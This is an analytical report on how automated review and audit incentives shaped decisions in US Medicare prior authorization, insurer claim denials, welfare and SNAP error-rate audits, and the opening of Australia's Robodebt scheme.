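Suppose a 74-year-old in Oklahoma has pain running from the back down one leg, and a doctor wants to inject a steroid near the spine. Oklahoma is in Medicare's trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The steps below follow the *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare.

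| Step | What happens | Who or what may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | The doctor's office sends the patient's and doctor's identifiers, the procedure and diagnosis codes, the number of injections planned within 120 days, and clinical notes | Staff or software |
| Code match | The company checks whether the codes bring the request within the trial | Software alone |
| Criteria | The company compares the notes with the local coverage determination | Software alone, if it finds that the request qualifies |
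| Approval | The company sends a provisional approval and a tracking number to put on the claim | Software alone |
| Refusal | The company declines to approve the request | A clinician with relevant expertise must review it |
| After a refusal | The doctor resubmits, asks to discuss the case, or treats the patient anyway and appeals when Medicare denies the claim | People on both sides |

The company normally has three days to decide, or two if a delay could seriously endanger the patient. A doctor can skip the request and give the injection, but the same company will then review the claim before Medicare pays.

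Matching the code is a simple lookup, but checking the criteria is harder. Medicare's local rules for these injections generally require at least four weeks of pain and four weeks of gentler treatment that didn't help, with some exceptions. A language model can read a note such as "tried physio, limited benefit", but the note doesn't show that the treatment lasted four weeks. If the software can't confirm that, the request goes to a clinician, who may refuse it for lack of evidence. The doctor can then resubmit the request with the dates of the physiotherapy sessions, and the software can approve it without anyone at the company reading it, even though the patient's condition hasn't changed.

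Software approves some cases on its own but does not deny any. CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible. Patients have little reason to object to a quick approval, and approving too much mostly harms the insurer. Patients' protection depends on how the clinician handles the remaining cases.

### Cigna's batch denials

ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checked whether a claim's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of those it would accept for the procedure. If it wasn't, the claim went to a doctor, who could sign refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Many states required a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refused it on medical grounds, which is presumably why Cigna had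 doctors sign the refusals.

Cigna called the reporting inaccurate. It said that PxDx sped up payment for routine, low-cost services, that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care, and that the system did not use AI. The last point is probably right, since a table of code pairs is enough for this kind of review, but a patient whose claim is refused can be left with a bill either way. Refusing payment after treatment can also discourage other patients from having the same test.

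Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. *The High-Stakes Healthcare AI Battles To Watch In 2026* (Albarazi, 2026) listed the case among those that could set legal limits on AI in health care. Potter reported in September that Cigna was still fighting it.

Of the disputed systems, PxDx is the most clearly connected to standard records. It needed a list and two codes that every claim already carried. A doctor formally made each decision, but if the reported times are right, the list effectively determined nearly all of them.

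### nH Predict and the length of a stay

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used a more complicated tool for elderly people recovering in nursing homes. Its subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. Medicare has long required nursing homes to file standard assessments of their patients, but it is unclear how much the database drew on those assessments.

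Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, summarizes the lawsuit that families filed in November 2023. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation before, the family says, the algorithm determined that he was done. The family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. Internal documents reported by the medical news site STAT set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to averages, it left staff little room to depart from the prediction.

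UnitedHealth has replied that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It says the prediction guides staff, families and care providers on what help a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. The staffing target is evidence that the tool does more than advise, though no court has yet tested that evidence.

The complaint about nH Predict alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their refusals, and that about 90 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Out of 100,000 refusals, that means 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody reviewed the other 99,800, so these figures alone are consistent with an error rate anywhere from 0.18 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. News stories often give the error rate as 90 per cent, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some reversals may rest on documents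 that the insurer hadn't seen the first time.

A better estimate comes from the federal health department's inspector general, whose office sampled requests that large Medicare Advantage insurers had refused in one week of 2019 and found that 13 per cent met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of care, so the figure is not specific to nH Predict. Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023. If the same share held, about 416,000 of those refusals were wrong. By Potter's figures, patients or doctors appealed only about 12 per cent of the refusals that year. An insurer that wrongly refuses care will therefore usually keep the money, so the institution's own loss from errors (e in the cost condition) is low.

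In October 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee reported that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022, while the company was automating more of its reviews. UnitedHealth said the report mischaracterized its practices. The timing suggests that the software may have contributed to the rise, but the figures do not separate its effect from that of stricter managers.

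The lawsuit has moved slowly. A federal judge in Minnesota let some of the claims go ahead in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose internal records on whether it had designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, Law360 reported. UnitedHealth later asked to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The families objected in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The docket kept by Georgetown Law lists an amended answer from UnitedHealth on 4 September and a new scheduling order on 18 September. Humana, which also used naviHealth's services, faces a similar suit.

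### Medicare's AI trial

Medicare's WISeR model started on 1 January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it through 2031. One company handles each state. The list of services under the model includes steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* (2026) calculates that about 207,500 of the 6.4 million people in traditional Medicare in the six states received at least one of the listed services in 2024.

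Medicare pays its regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* puts the share at up to 20 per cent, citing the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. CMS reduces a company's payment if its quality scores are poor, by 5 to 10 per cent according to records EFF obtained by suing the agency.

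On a treatment that costs $1,000, a company with a 20 per cent share earns nothing for an approval and $200 for a refusal that stands. A 10 per cent penalty lowers that to $180. The company gets nothing if the patient wins an appeal, but even if half the refused patients appealed and won, a refusal would still earn an average of $90. CMS argues that other terms discourage wrong refusals, because the company must review unlimited resubmissions at its own expense and can be removed from the trial for inaccuracy. Removal may be the stronger deterrent, since in this example neither the penalty nor a normal rate of appeal makes refusing less profitable than approving.

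The trial started badly. EFF's records include one request that went unanswered for 83 days. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told the Arizona company that it had apparently sent none. Both companies largely blamed the rushed start. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until it was ready. In an April survey by Washington's hospital association, 16 hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

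Refusals were common too. In Texas, the company approved about 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to the Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Medicare Advantage plans often approve more than 90 per cent, but they review many more kinds of care, and CMS picked the WISeR services because it suspected they were overused. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and the one in Washington refused more than it approved. These counts can't show how many of the refused patients should have had the treatment.

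The best evidence so far on the trial's effects comes from a *JAMA* study, summarized in the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Hannah Neprash and colleagues compared patients in the six states with those elsewhere, over the two years before the launch and the six months after. Steroid injections for back pain fell by 15 per cent relative to the other states, and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, which makes it much more likely that the trial caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21 per cent in the first quarter to 9 per cent in the second, perhaps as doctors learned what to submit. The researchers cannot say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

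The study also can't isolate AI's contribution, because it compares states that require permission with states that don't, and no state in the trial uses the same rules with only human reviewers.

In May 2026 GAO concluded that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, and that the health department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. GAO found that the notice imposed new requirements on doctors and could change the outcome of their claims, rejecting the department's argument that it was only guidance. It also found, in a passage Hanson quotes, that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies. CMS maintains that coverage has not changed.

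GAO's finding let Democrats seek a Senate vote to repeal the trial without facing a filibuster. They lost 46 to 50 in July, along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A Republican-led House committee had approved a ban on funding WISeR in June, but that bill stalled. A temporary spending law kept the trial running in early December. The law expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

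### Written criteria and the reason to refuse

CMS says it chose services for WISeR partly because they had "existing publicly available coverage criteria". It applied this condition state by state, including skin substitutes only where a local coverage determination for them is in force. The product and the suspected waste are the same in the excluded states, so the written criteria determined where automated review could be used. Such criteria may not always be required, since a planning document in EFF's records raised the possibility of adding medications without public criteria.

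Yet the criteria and codes had existed for years. Medicare Advantage plans and traditional Medicare use the same procedure codes and much the same coverage rules, but in 2023 the private plans made more than 100 times as many prior authorization decisions. The plans receive a largely fixed payment for each member, so they gain when a member uses less care. Traditional Medicare's regional contractors recover the cost of a review but keep none of the savings from refusing a claim. WISeR gave reviewers in traditional Medicare a similar reason to refuse, and automated review began with it. Politics and better AI may also explain the timing, but codes and criteria alone had not been enough to bring about automated review.

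WISeR also replaced few people, because hardly anyone in traditional Medicare had been reviewing these treatments beforehand. The companies mostly added new checks, and hospitals in Washington hired staff to handle them. The cost condition assumes a fixed number of cases, N. But when software makes each check cheaper and each refusal saves money, an insurer has good reason to raise N by checking more of what doctors do.

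### Electronic requests and published figures

A federal rule CMS adopted in January 2024 covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and plans sold on the federal insurance exchange. It does not apply to WISeR or to prescription drugs. From 2026, insurers must give a specific reason for each refusal, and most must answer ordinary requests within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Insurers had to publish their first yearly figures on approvals, refusals, appeals and waiting times by the end of March 2026. By 2027, they must connect their systems to doctors' record software so that doctors can use it to check whether a treatment needs permission, see which documents the insurer requires, and send the request.

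The electronic connection will make automation easier. Insurers have to put their documentation requirements into a form that a computer can use, and requests will arrive as data instead of faxes. That lowers the set-up cost and the cost per case, both for insurers that automate decisions and for doctors who automate requests. The patient in Oklahoma would benefit from a similar system if it asked for the physiotherapy dates before the doctor sent the request. Insurers have separately pledged to approve most requests in real time by 2027, which would be nearly impossible if people had to read each one.

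Because insurers must give reasons for refusals, a doctor can see why a request was refused and answer the objection or appeal. The published figures reveal much less, since an insurer can combine all kinds of care. If a plan received a million requests a year and refused 40,000, its published refusal rate would be 4 per cent. Suppose 20,000 of those requests were for rehabilitation, and the plan refused 2,000 of them. If new software doubled the rehabilitation refusals to 4,000, the published rate would rise only to 4.2 per cent. A change as large as the one Senate staff found at UnitedHealthcare could therefore go almost unnoticed. Insurers also don't have to publish how many refusals began with a recommendation from software.

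### Laws that reserve refusals to clinicians

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI to review requests but forbids the AI to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified, licensed professional may do that. The tool must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not rely solely on group data. State regulators may inspect it. A 2025 Texas law bars automated systems from making refusals, even in part. An Arizona law passed the same year requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical refusal individually and exercise independent judgement.

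These laws do not cover many of the people in the disputes above. States generally cannot regulate coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would not have helped a Californian in Gene Lokken's position. States also cannot apply their insurance laws to employers that pay for their workers' care directly, as most large employers do. Federal rules require a clinician to review refusals made on medical grounds in Medicare Advantage, and CMS told the plans in 2024 that an algorithm may assist a decision but must not override the patient's individual circumstances.

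No published study appears to show that SB 1120 has changed refusal rates, appeals or waiting times. Such an effect would be hard to detect because California required a licensed professional to make medical refusals long before its law mentioned AI. The newer parts of the law, on individual circumstances and inspection, might matter more, but only if regulators check how insurers follow them.

A clinician's review can change many outcomes or almost none. Based on the approval rates above, physicians in the WISeR trial in Texas approved about 58 per cent of the requests that had not passed at first, although new documents may explain some of those approvals. Cigna's paperwork also recorded a doctor's review of each refusal, but those reviews took 1.2 seconds each.

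## Welfare benefits in the United States: error-rate audits and eligibility work

In 1977 federal auditors helped the District of Columbia introduce a formula that predicted which welfare payments were wrong. They built it from cases the District's own auditors had already checked, so it is easier to trace how oversight records led to software here than in consumer lending or health insurance. But the formula only determined which files a caseworker would open first, and the District wanted it mainly because it had too few caseworkers.

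The federal government audits states' welfare cases because it pays for much of the aid while the states decide who gets it. Starting in the 1960s, it gradually replaced its older audits with "quality control," in which auditors recheck a random sample of cases in each state to estimate what share of the money went to the wrong people or was paid in the wrong amounts. In 2025 Congress made high error estimates in food assistance far more expensive for states, and Michigan officials have cited the new law as a reason for using AI to read case files.

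### What caseworkers could decide

Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main American cash programme for poor families from 1935 to 1996. States ran it, and the federal government repaid about 55 per cent of what they spent. In *Legality, Bureaucracy, and Class in the Welfare System*, William Simon (1983), a law professor who had represented welfare recipients in Boston, describes how the work changed. The early rules, he explains, were brief and left a lot to the caseworker. A family without a washing machine might get extra money for laundry, and a diabetic might get extra for food. A car did not count against a family that "needed" it. Caseworkers visited applicants at home and were supposed to believe them unless something looked wrong.

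The same discretion let caseworkers police people's private lives. Some states refused aid to a mother who had a man in the house, and workers made night visits to look for one. Few caseworkers were trained to make delicate judgements. In 1960 only 1.2 per cent had finished the two years of graduate study required for a master's degree in social work.

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, most states stopped counting many individual needs and moved towards a standard sum for each family size. Later rules allowed a car worth less than $1,500 and replaced the deduction for expenses "reasonably attributable" to a job with a flat $75 a month. A programmer could code either of these later rules in a line, while the old ones required somebody to judge what was necessary or reasonable.

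A precise rule could still give the wrong answer. Around 1980, Massachusetts told workers to average an applicant's last three weekly pay stubs and multiply by 4.3 to get a monthly income. Suppose a mother earns $100 a week but works only three weeks a month. She makes $300, but the calculation yields $430, so her grant is $130 too low. Simon describes a worker who knew the instructions defeated their purpose in such a case but felt bound to follow the handbook.

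### Separation in 1972, penalties in 1973

Until the early 1970s, the same caseworker often counselled a family and set its payment. In 1972 the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) ordered states to separate the two jobs. Supporters argued that families should not have to accept counselling to get money, and that specialized staff would be more efficient. Nearly all the workers who were, or hoped to become, social workers moved to the counselling jobs. States gave the people who calculated benefits titles such as "eligibility technician" and lowered the educational requirements for the job. A Massachusetts official told Simon that the department was trying to get "the people who think like bank tellers in".

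Federal audits of the payments began before this but were weak. Simon explains that under the original audits, the federal government withheld money only for wrong payments in the cases auditors had checked. *Legislation Needed to Improve Program for Reducing Erroneous Welfare Payments* (Staats, 1977), by the head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), dates quality control, which eventually replaced those audits, to 1964. In 1970 HEW set limits of 3 per cent for ineligible cases and 5 per cent for overpaid ones, but 19 states still had no working audit in early 1973. In December 1972 HEW proposed to stop paying its share of any erroneous payment. In April 1973 it announced a milder version, under which a state would lose federal money only on errors above the limits.

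So the penalties cannot have caused the separation of casework from benefit calculation, which Simon considers the most important step in pushing social workers out. Trials of the separation began in the late 1960s. The earlier audits might have encouraged it a little, but its supporters mostly gave other reasons.

Measured errors fell quickly once HEW threatened penalties. Between the middle of 1973 and the first half of 1976, ineligible cases fell from about 10 to 5.5 per cent of the total and overpaid cases from about 23 to 13.9 per cent. HEW postponed the penalties, then withdrew them in March 1977 after courts ruled in 1976 that its error limits were arbitrary. Congress later set its own penalties. GAO's *Managing Welfare* (1986) found that by 1984 error rates in AFDC, Medicaid and food stamps had dropped to nearly half their original levels.

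Some of this improvement was probably not real. Simon cites a study that attributed half of the fall in AFDC overpayments from 1975 to 1977 to heavier workloads for the auditors, who had less time for each case and so found fewer mistakes. GAO's *Better Management Information* (1980) recommended ending the penalties, warning that they gave states a reason to find fewer errors. Three years earlier, GAO had asked Congress to create a financial incentive.

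The share of cases with any error fell from 41 per cent in 1973 to 25 per cent in 1976, and consultants cited in Simon's essay estimated that a third of this fall came from simpler and more explicit eligibility rules. A state that wanted to avoid penalties therefore had a good reason to replace judgement with rules, and those rules later made it easier to calculate benefits by computer.

### Rules, clerks and eligible families

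Simon argues that lawyers and managers together transformed welfare offices. Lawyers for the poor wanted to stop caseworkers from abusing their discretion, while managers wanted to control costs. Both favoured explicit rules and close supervision, which turned front-line workers into clerks. In 1975 consultants timed Massachusetts welfare workers with stopwatches and divided their work into more than 1,000 activities, allowing one minute to "pull case folder".

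The audits also encouraged the use of fixed rules, because auditors and workers disagree more often about a vague standard than about a fixed rule, and each disagreement can count as an error. One Massachusetts regulation counted a bank account only if the money was "actually and currently available" to the family. Relatives had sometimes opened accounts in a child's name, and deciding whether the family could use that money could involve trust law. Auditors cited errors in these cases without explaining why, and some workers responded by counting every account.

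In 1979 the federal Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) announced that 14.9 per cent of Massachusetts welfare payments were wrong and threatened a penalty of nearly $5 million. About 41 per cent of that error rate came from missing proof that recipients had Social Security numbers or had registered for a work programme. The state pulled every recipient's file and threatened to end payments where this proof was missing, even though HEW had found that the state welfare department was responsible for most of these errors. Some families lost benefits, at least for a time.

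One of Simon's clients lost her benefits because she needed letters from four schools and one school's office was closed for August. When she brought the last letter, her worker told her it was too late. The worker did not mention that the client could get her payments back immediately by applying at another desk.

The penalties covered overpayments and payments to ineligible people, but not wrongful refusals. A state could therefore lower its penalized error rate by resolving doubtful cases against the applicant, while refusing more people who qualified. Simon cites a statistical study of 1975 to 1977 that found a "fairly severe tradeoff" between improper payments and wrongful refusals.

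It is less clear that the new system turned away more eligible people overall. Simon relies heavily on Massachusetts and acknowledges that stories from aggrieved recipients may be unrepresentative. At most half of eligible families in New York City received AFDC around 1960, while national estimates were 87 per cent for 1975 and 74 per cent for 1976. Simon attributes much of the increase to legal aid, community groups and weaker stigma, and suggests that the reforms may just have replaced one way of losing benefits with another.

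By 1983, computers were increasingly determining eligibility and issuing payments. Simon's explanation is that "mechanization requires formalization", meaning a computer can decide eligibility only if the rules are explicit. Automation also took decisions away from local offices. In Massachusetts, an office that could once write an emergency cheque on the spot had to send a request to the central computer, and the money took ten days or more to arrive.

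The penalties can't have been essential to this change. Simon notes similar developments in Social Security, where the federal government pays benefits directly, so there was no state budget to penalize. The movement towards rules already had plenty of other support, and the AFDC audits probably strengthened it.

### A formula built from audited cases

Federal rules required states to review every AFDC case every six months. The District of Columbia had about 31,300 cases but only enough staff to review about 20 per cent of them in that time, and it chose cases for review alphabetically. GAO's *Welfare Payments Reduced* (1979) describes how GAO and the District found a better way to choose them.

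The team started with 2,481 cases that the District's quality-control staff had audited between July 1974 and December 1975. Each was a labelled past case, with facts about a family and the auditors' verdict on its payment. The team thought of 74 characteristics that might predict an error and kept the 17 that were already in computer files. It used 833 of the cases to build the formulas and the other 1,648 to test them. It used discriminant analysis, a statistical method, to pick the seven to nine characteristics that best separated wrong payments from right ones and to give each a weight.

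GAO kept the real weights secret but published an invented set to show how the scoring worked. In that example, earnings add 116.5 points, a child under six adds 69.0, and an adult in the group receiving aid adds 53.5. A working mother with a toddler scores 239 and one without a job scores 122.5, so a caseworker reviews the working mother first.

The team wrote three formulas, each for a different goal. The District chose the one that looked for overpayments of $100 or more a month. GAO estimated how it would have done if staff had reviewed 20 per cent of the cases from late 1975, and compared it with a random sample and with a ranking that District officials had based on their own experience:

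| How staff choose cases | Ineligible | Overpaid | Underpaid | Average net monthly overpayment per case reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' ranking | 18% | 41% | 14% | $32 |
| Random sample | 13% | 24% | 7% | $42 |
| High-overpayment formula | 21% | 36% | 5% | $76 |

Of the cases the officials ranked highest, 73 per cent contained a mistake. The formula was much better than the officials at finding large overpayments, but it was the worst of the three at finding families whose payments were too low, which nobody had designed it to do.

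The District began using the formula in May 1977. Over the first ten months, caseworkers reviewed 8,576 cases and found errors in more than half. The average net overpayment was $53.49 a month, compared with $39.00 in the random audit for the first half of 1977. GAO estimated the reduction in wrong payments over a year at about $3.5 million, or about 4 per cent of the District's annual AFDC spending. This was nearly double what GAO thought the District's own procedures could have achieved. The near-doubling depends on a projection, but the comparison with the random audit is reasonably strong evidence that the formula worked, especially because quality-control auditors generally looked harder for errors than caseworkers did.

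The formula was cheap because federal audits had already produced verdicts on more than 2,000 cases, which reduced the set-up cost, F, in the cost condition. GAO says that the District only had to write a program to calculate the scores and rank the cases. Like other labels taken from people's decisions, those verdicts could also pass the auditors' mistakes on to the formula.

The District needed a formula because it was short of staff. About 69 per cent of its cases had gone more than six months without action, compared with less than 10 per cent in most states. The formula replaced alphabetical selection of cases, but caseworkers still decided whether each payment was right. The formula also didn't solve the District's larger problem with errors. GAO later reported that the District was still working on a plan to cut its error rate to 4 per cent by September 1982, partly through better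 manuals and training.

### How auditors measure errors in food assistance

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), formerly food stamps, helped more than 37 million people buy groceries in March 2026. States decide who qualifies, under rules from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), and the federal government has always paid the full cost of the benefits.

Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, explain how the audits work. Each state reviews a random sample of households, interviewing people again and spending more time on each case than the original worker had. Federal staff then recheck about a third of the sample. The result is the payment error rate:

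payment error rate = (overpayments + underpayments) ÷ total benefits paid.

Suppose auditors check 100 households that each receive $300 a month, for a total of $30,000. One household is ineligible, so its whole $300 is an error. Five others get $150 too much, which adds $750, and three get $200 too little, which adds another $600 because underpayments don't cancel out overpayments. The errors total $1,650, so the rate is 5.5 per cent. If ten more households each got $50 too much, the rate would stay the same, because in fiscal 2026 auditors ignore errors of $58 or less.

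The rate would also stay the same if the state had wrongly refused 20 other families. USDA measures mistakes in refusals and terminations separately, but a state's bill under the new law depends only on the payment error rate. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* reports that one in three applicants are refused because they didn't complete the application process, not because they are ineligible.

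### Michigan's bill

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more to pay part of their residents' SNAP benefits from October 2027. The national rate for fiscal 2025 was 10.62 per cent, according to USDA (2026), down from 10.93 per cent the year before.

Michigan's rate was 9.89 per cent, which puts it in the 10 per cent bracket. Muskegon Tribune's *Michigan set to lose millions under Trump SNAP reforms* puts a 10 per cent share at more than $320 million, which implies total benefits of about $3.2 billion. If that total stays the same, Michigan's possible bills are:

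| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Michigan's annual bill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | none | $0 |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% | $160 million |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% | $320 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $480 million |

Michigan can use its 2025 or 2026 payment error rate for the first year. After that, each bill depends on the rate from three years earlier. The state is spending $37.5 million to lower its rate, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*. Getting below 8 per cent would save $160 million a year, so even a one-in-four chance of doing so for a single year would bring expected savings greater than the amount spent.

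Congress delayed payments for places with error rates of about 13.3 per cent or more, so a state at 12 per cent must pay sooner than one at 14 per cent. Lieb (2026), in *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon*, reports that Alaska, with a rate above 23 per cent, will get at least another year before it has to pay, as will five other states and the District of Columbia.

Luck also has a large effect on a state's bill. In 2023 the federal part of the audit covered between 155 and 428 cases in each state, and Bauer and Schanzenbach put the average standard error at about 1.1 percentage points. If Michigan's true error rate is 9.89 per cent and its standard error is average, the next audit would have about a 46 per cent chance of producing a rate of 10 per cent or more, even if nothing in the state's offices changed. A rate that high would raise Michigan's bill by $160 million.

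For the same reason, the official rate is a poor test of new software. If an AI tool cut Michigan's true error rate by one percentage point, the measured rate would still have about a one-in-four chance of rising the following year. The state would need a larger test of its own to find out whether the tool worked.

### AI projects in Michigan and Nevada

In March 2026 David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health and human services department, told state senators about an "AI case reading tool" that checks files before benefits are paid. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that staff can check only relatively few cases by hand, while the tool can scan all of them and flag those most likely to contain a payment error. It uses Google's Vertex AI platform. A department spokesperson said the tool was part of its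 preparation for the new federal law and that eligibility staff remained responsible for every decision.

This is good evidence that the error penalty hastened the project, because the department said so and the tool looks for the kind of error that the law penalizes. The tool is much like the District's formula, except that its AI reads the file instead of scoring a few facts. It isn't known whether Michigan used its past audits to develop or test the tool, and a general-purpose language model might not have needed them.

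According to the department, the tool adds a check and keeps a worker in the decision. The state hasn't explained the details that determine whether the worker's review is real. In July 2026 the ACLU of Michigan asked for records on the tool's accuracy, on its results for people with limited English, and on whether staff can see its reasoning or only its output (*Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications*, 2026). It also argued that the penalty encourages a state to err towards refusal. In the cost condition, a payment that the AI wrongly lets through adds to e, the state's loss from errors, but a worker's refusal of a family that the AI wrongly flagged adds almost nothing.

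Michigan has reason to be careful because of MiDAS, a system it introduced in 2013 to find fraud in unemployment claims. Within two years, the state had used it to accuse more than 40,000 people. The state's auditor later reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93 per cent. MiDAS sometimes averaged a person's income instead of checking each pay period, much as the Massachusetts worksheet had done and Australia's Robodebt scheme later did. Knezek told the senators that the new tool could target cases "most likely for fraud", but State of Michigan's *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* states that the error rate does not measure fraud and that most errors are unintentional.

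Nevada has hired the software company SAS to help it find errors. A state official quoted by SAS hoped that data analysis and continuous income checks would together lower the error rate by up to two points and bring it below 6 per cent. SAS reports that caseworkers using its software found $130,000 in monthly overpayments within two months. This figure comes from the seller and leaves out underpayments. It shows that the software can find some errors, but not how many it misses or how often it flags correct payments. The 6 per cent target is weaker evidence of the law's influence than Michigan's statement, since USDA (2025) already required states above that level to submit a plan for reducing errors.

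### The merit-staff requirement

Federal law allows only merit-system employees to certify households for SNAP. These are public employees hired and promoted for their qualifications under civil-service rules. Contractors may help people apply and collect their documents, but may not decide whether they qualify. Like the requirement that an American physician interpret every mammogram, this rule keeps a person in the process no matter how good the software becomes.

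USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo from February of that year, explains how much software can do around that person. States only have to notify USDA if they use bots for certain set tasks that follow fixed rules. They need approval in advance for machine learning, and for software that flags cases for extra review. The memo's examples include these:

| State | What the bot does | What the public employee does |
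|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fills in some renewal applications and flags mismatches | Reviews the case and renews it |
| Illinois and New Mexico | Processes a periodic report if nothing has changed | Handles incomplete reports and changes |
| Texas | Starts ending benefits for a person living alone if official death records match exactly | No step listed before the notice goes out |

In Illinois and New Mexico, bots complete the easy cases by themselves. USDA accepts this because the bots follow fixed steps and use no discretion. The Texas bot goes further because its notice starts the process of taking benefits away. A living person wrongly recorded as dead would have to notice the letter and object.

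An AI case reader that flags discrepancies appears to need approval under the memo. A state requesting approval must explain how the technology would affect access to benefits and the duties of public employees, and how someone could audit its actions in an appeal. The ACLU of Michigan asked whether the state had sought approval for its tool and, if not, why not. The memo is guidance without the force of law, but the merit-staff requirement is in the statute.

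The requirement that merit-system staff certify households may weaken. USDA's memo *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (May 2026) said the department was reviewing how the rule fits with new federal guidance that gives states more choice over staffing. It invited states to propose trials in which people outside the merit system certify households. The memo does not mention AI, and a person would still make the decision in such a trial. But a state might then buy software from a company that also employs the people who approve the software's output, and those people would have less reason than civil servants to question it.

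The existing rule also has a gap, because it specifies who must decide but not how long they must spend or what they must read. A public employee could comply by approving a prepared renewal in a few seconds, much as Cigna's doctors reportedly signed refusals in batches.

### Staff shortages, caseloads and budgets

Many states automated parts of SNAP without prompting from the 2025 law. USDA's February memo came out five months before the law, and the bots it describes were already in use or under way. The memo presents automation as a way to manage workloads and staffing, which probably better explains software that fills in forms and answers routine questions. Feeding America (2026), a network of food banks, also attributes many of the errors to staff shortages and outdated technology.

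Rising caseloads don't explain the newest projects well, because the number of people receiving SNAP fell by nearly five million, more than 11 per cent, in the year to March 2026. But each case may take longer, because the 2025 law also expanded work requirements and someone has to check whether recipients meet them.

The effect of budget pressure is harder to separate from that of the error penalty, because the same law increased both. In October 2026 the states' share of SNAP's administrative costs rose from 50 to 75 per cent, which gives states a reason to buy labour-saving software. But Michigan's case reader adds a check to files that staff already process, so avoiding the error penalty is a more likely motive than cutting the payroll.

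Lieb describes a survey in which many state agencies also planned to respond to the penalty by adding staff to work on errors. More than a quarter of the agencies that answered said they could consider narrowing eligibility if they had to pay part of the benefits, and four said they could consider leaving SNAP.

The nine states with error rates below 6 per cent may eventually provide a useful comparison. They are already sure to owe nothing in the first year, so if they adopt AI case readers as quickly as the other states, staff shortages or better software would be a more convincing explanation than the penalty. The comparison will be imperfect because a state such as Nebraska, at 5.9 per cent, could easily exceed 6 per cent in the next audit.

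## Robodebt in Australia: income records and automated debt notices

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's scheme known as Robodebt used employers' yearly tax reports to claim debts from people who had received welfare benefits. The government collected these reports to oversee taxpayers. Benefit law required information on how much a person had earned in each fortnight, which the reports did not include. Courts and a public inquiry later rejected the method, and the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

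### Yearly income and fortnightly benefits

Australian employers deduct income tax from wages and send it to the Australian Taxation Office. At the time, they also told the tax office once a year how much they had paid each employee. A yearly total was enough to check a tax return, because the tax depends on income over the whole financial year, from July to June. Employers also gave a period of employment, but they did not have to be more precise than the financial year.

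The Social Security Act 1991 based each benefit payment on the person's income in that fortnight, because benefits are meant to help people when they earn little or nothing. Recipients reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink.

Australian agencies have matched income data in some form for more than 30 years, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The department compared the employer's yearly figure with what the recipient had declared. A mismatch could mean that the person had under-reported their income or had earned the money while not on benefits.

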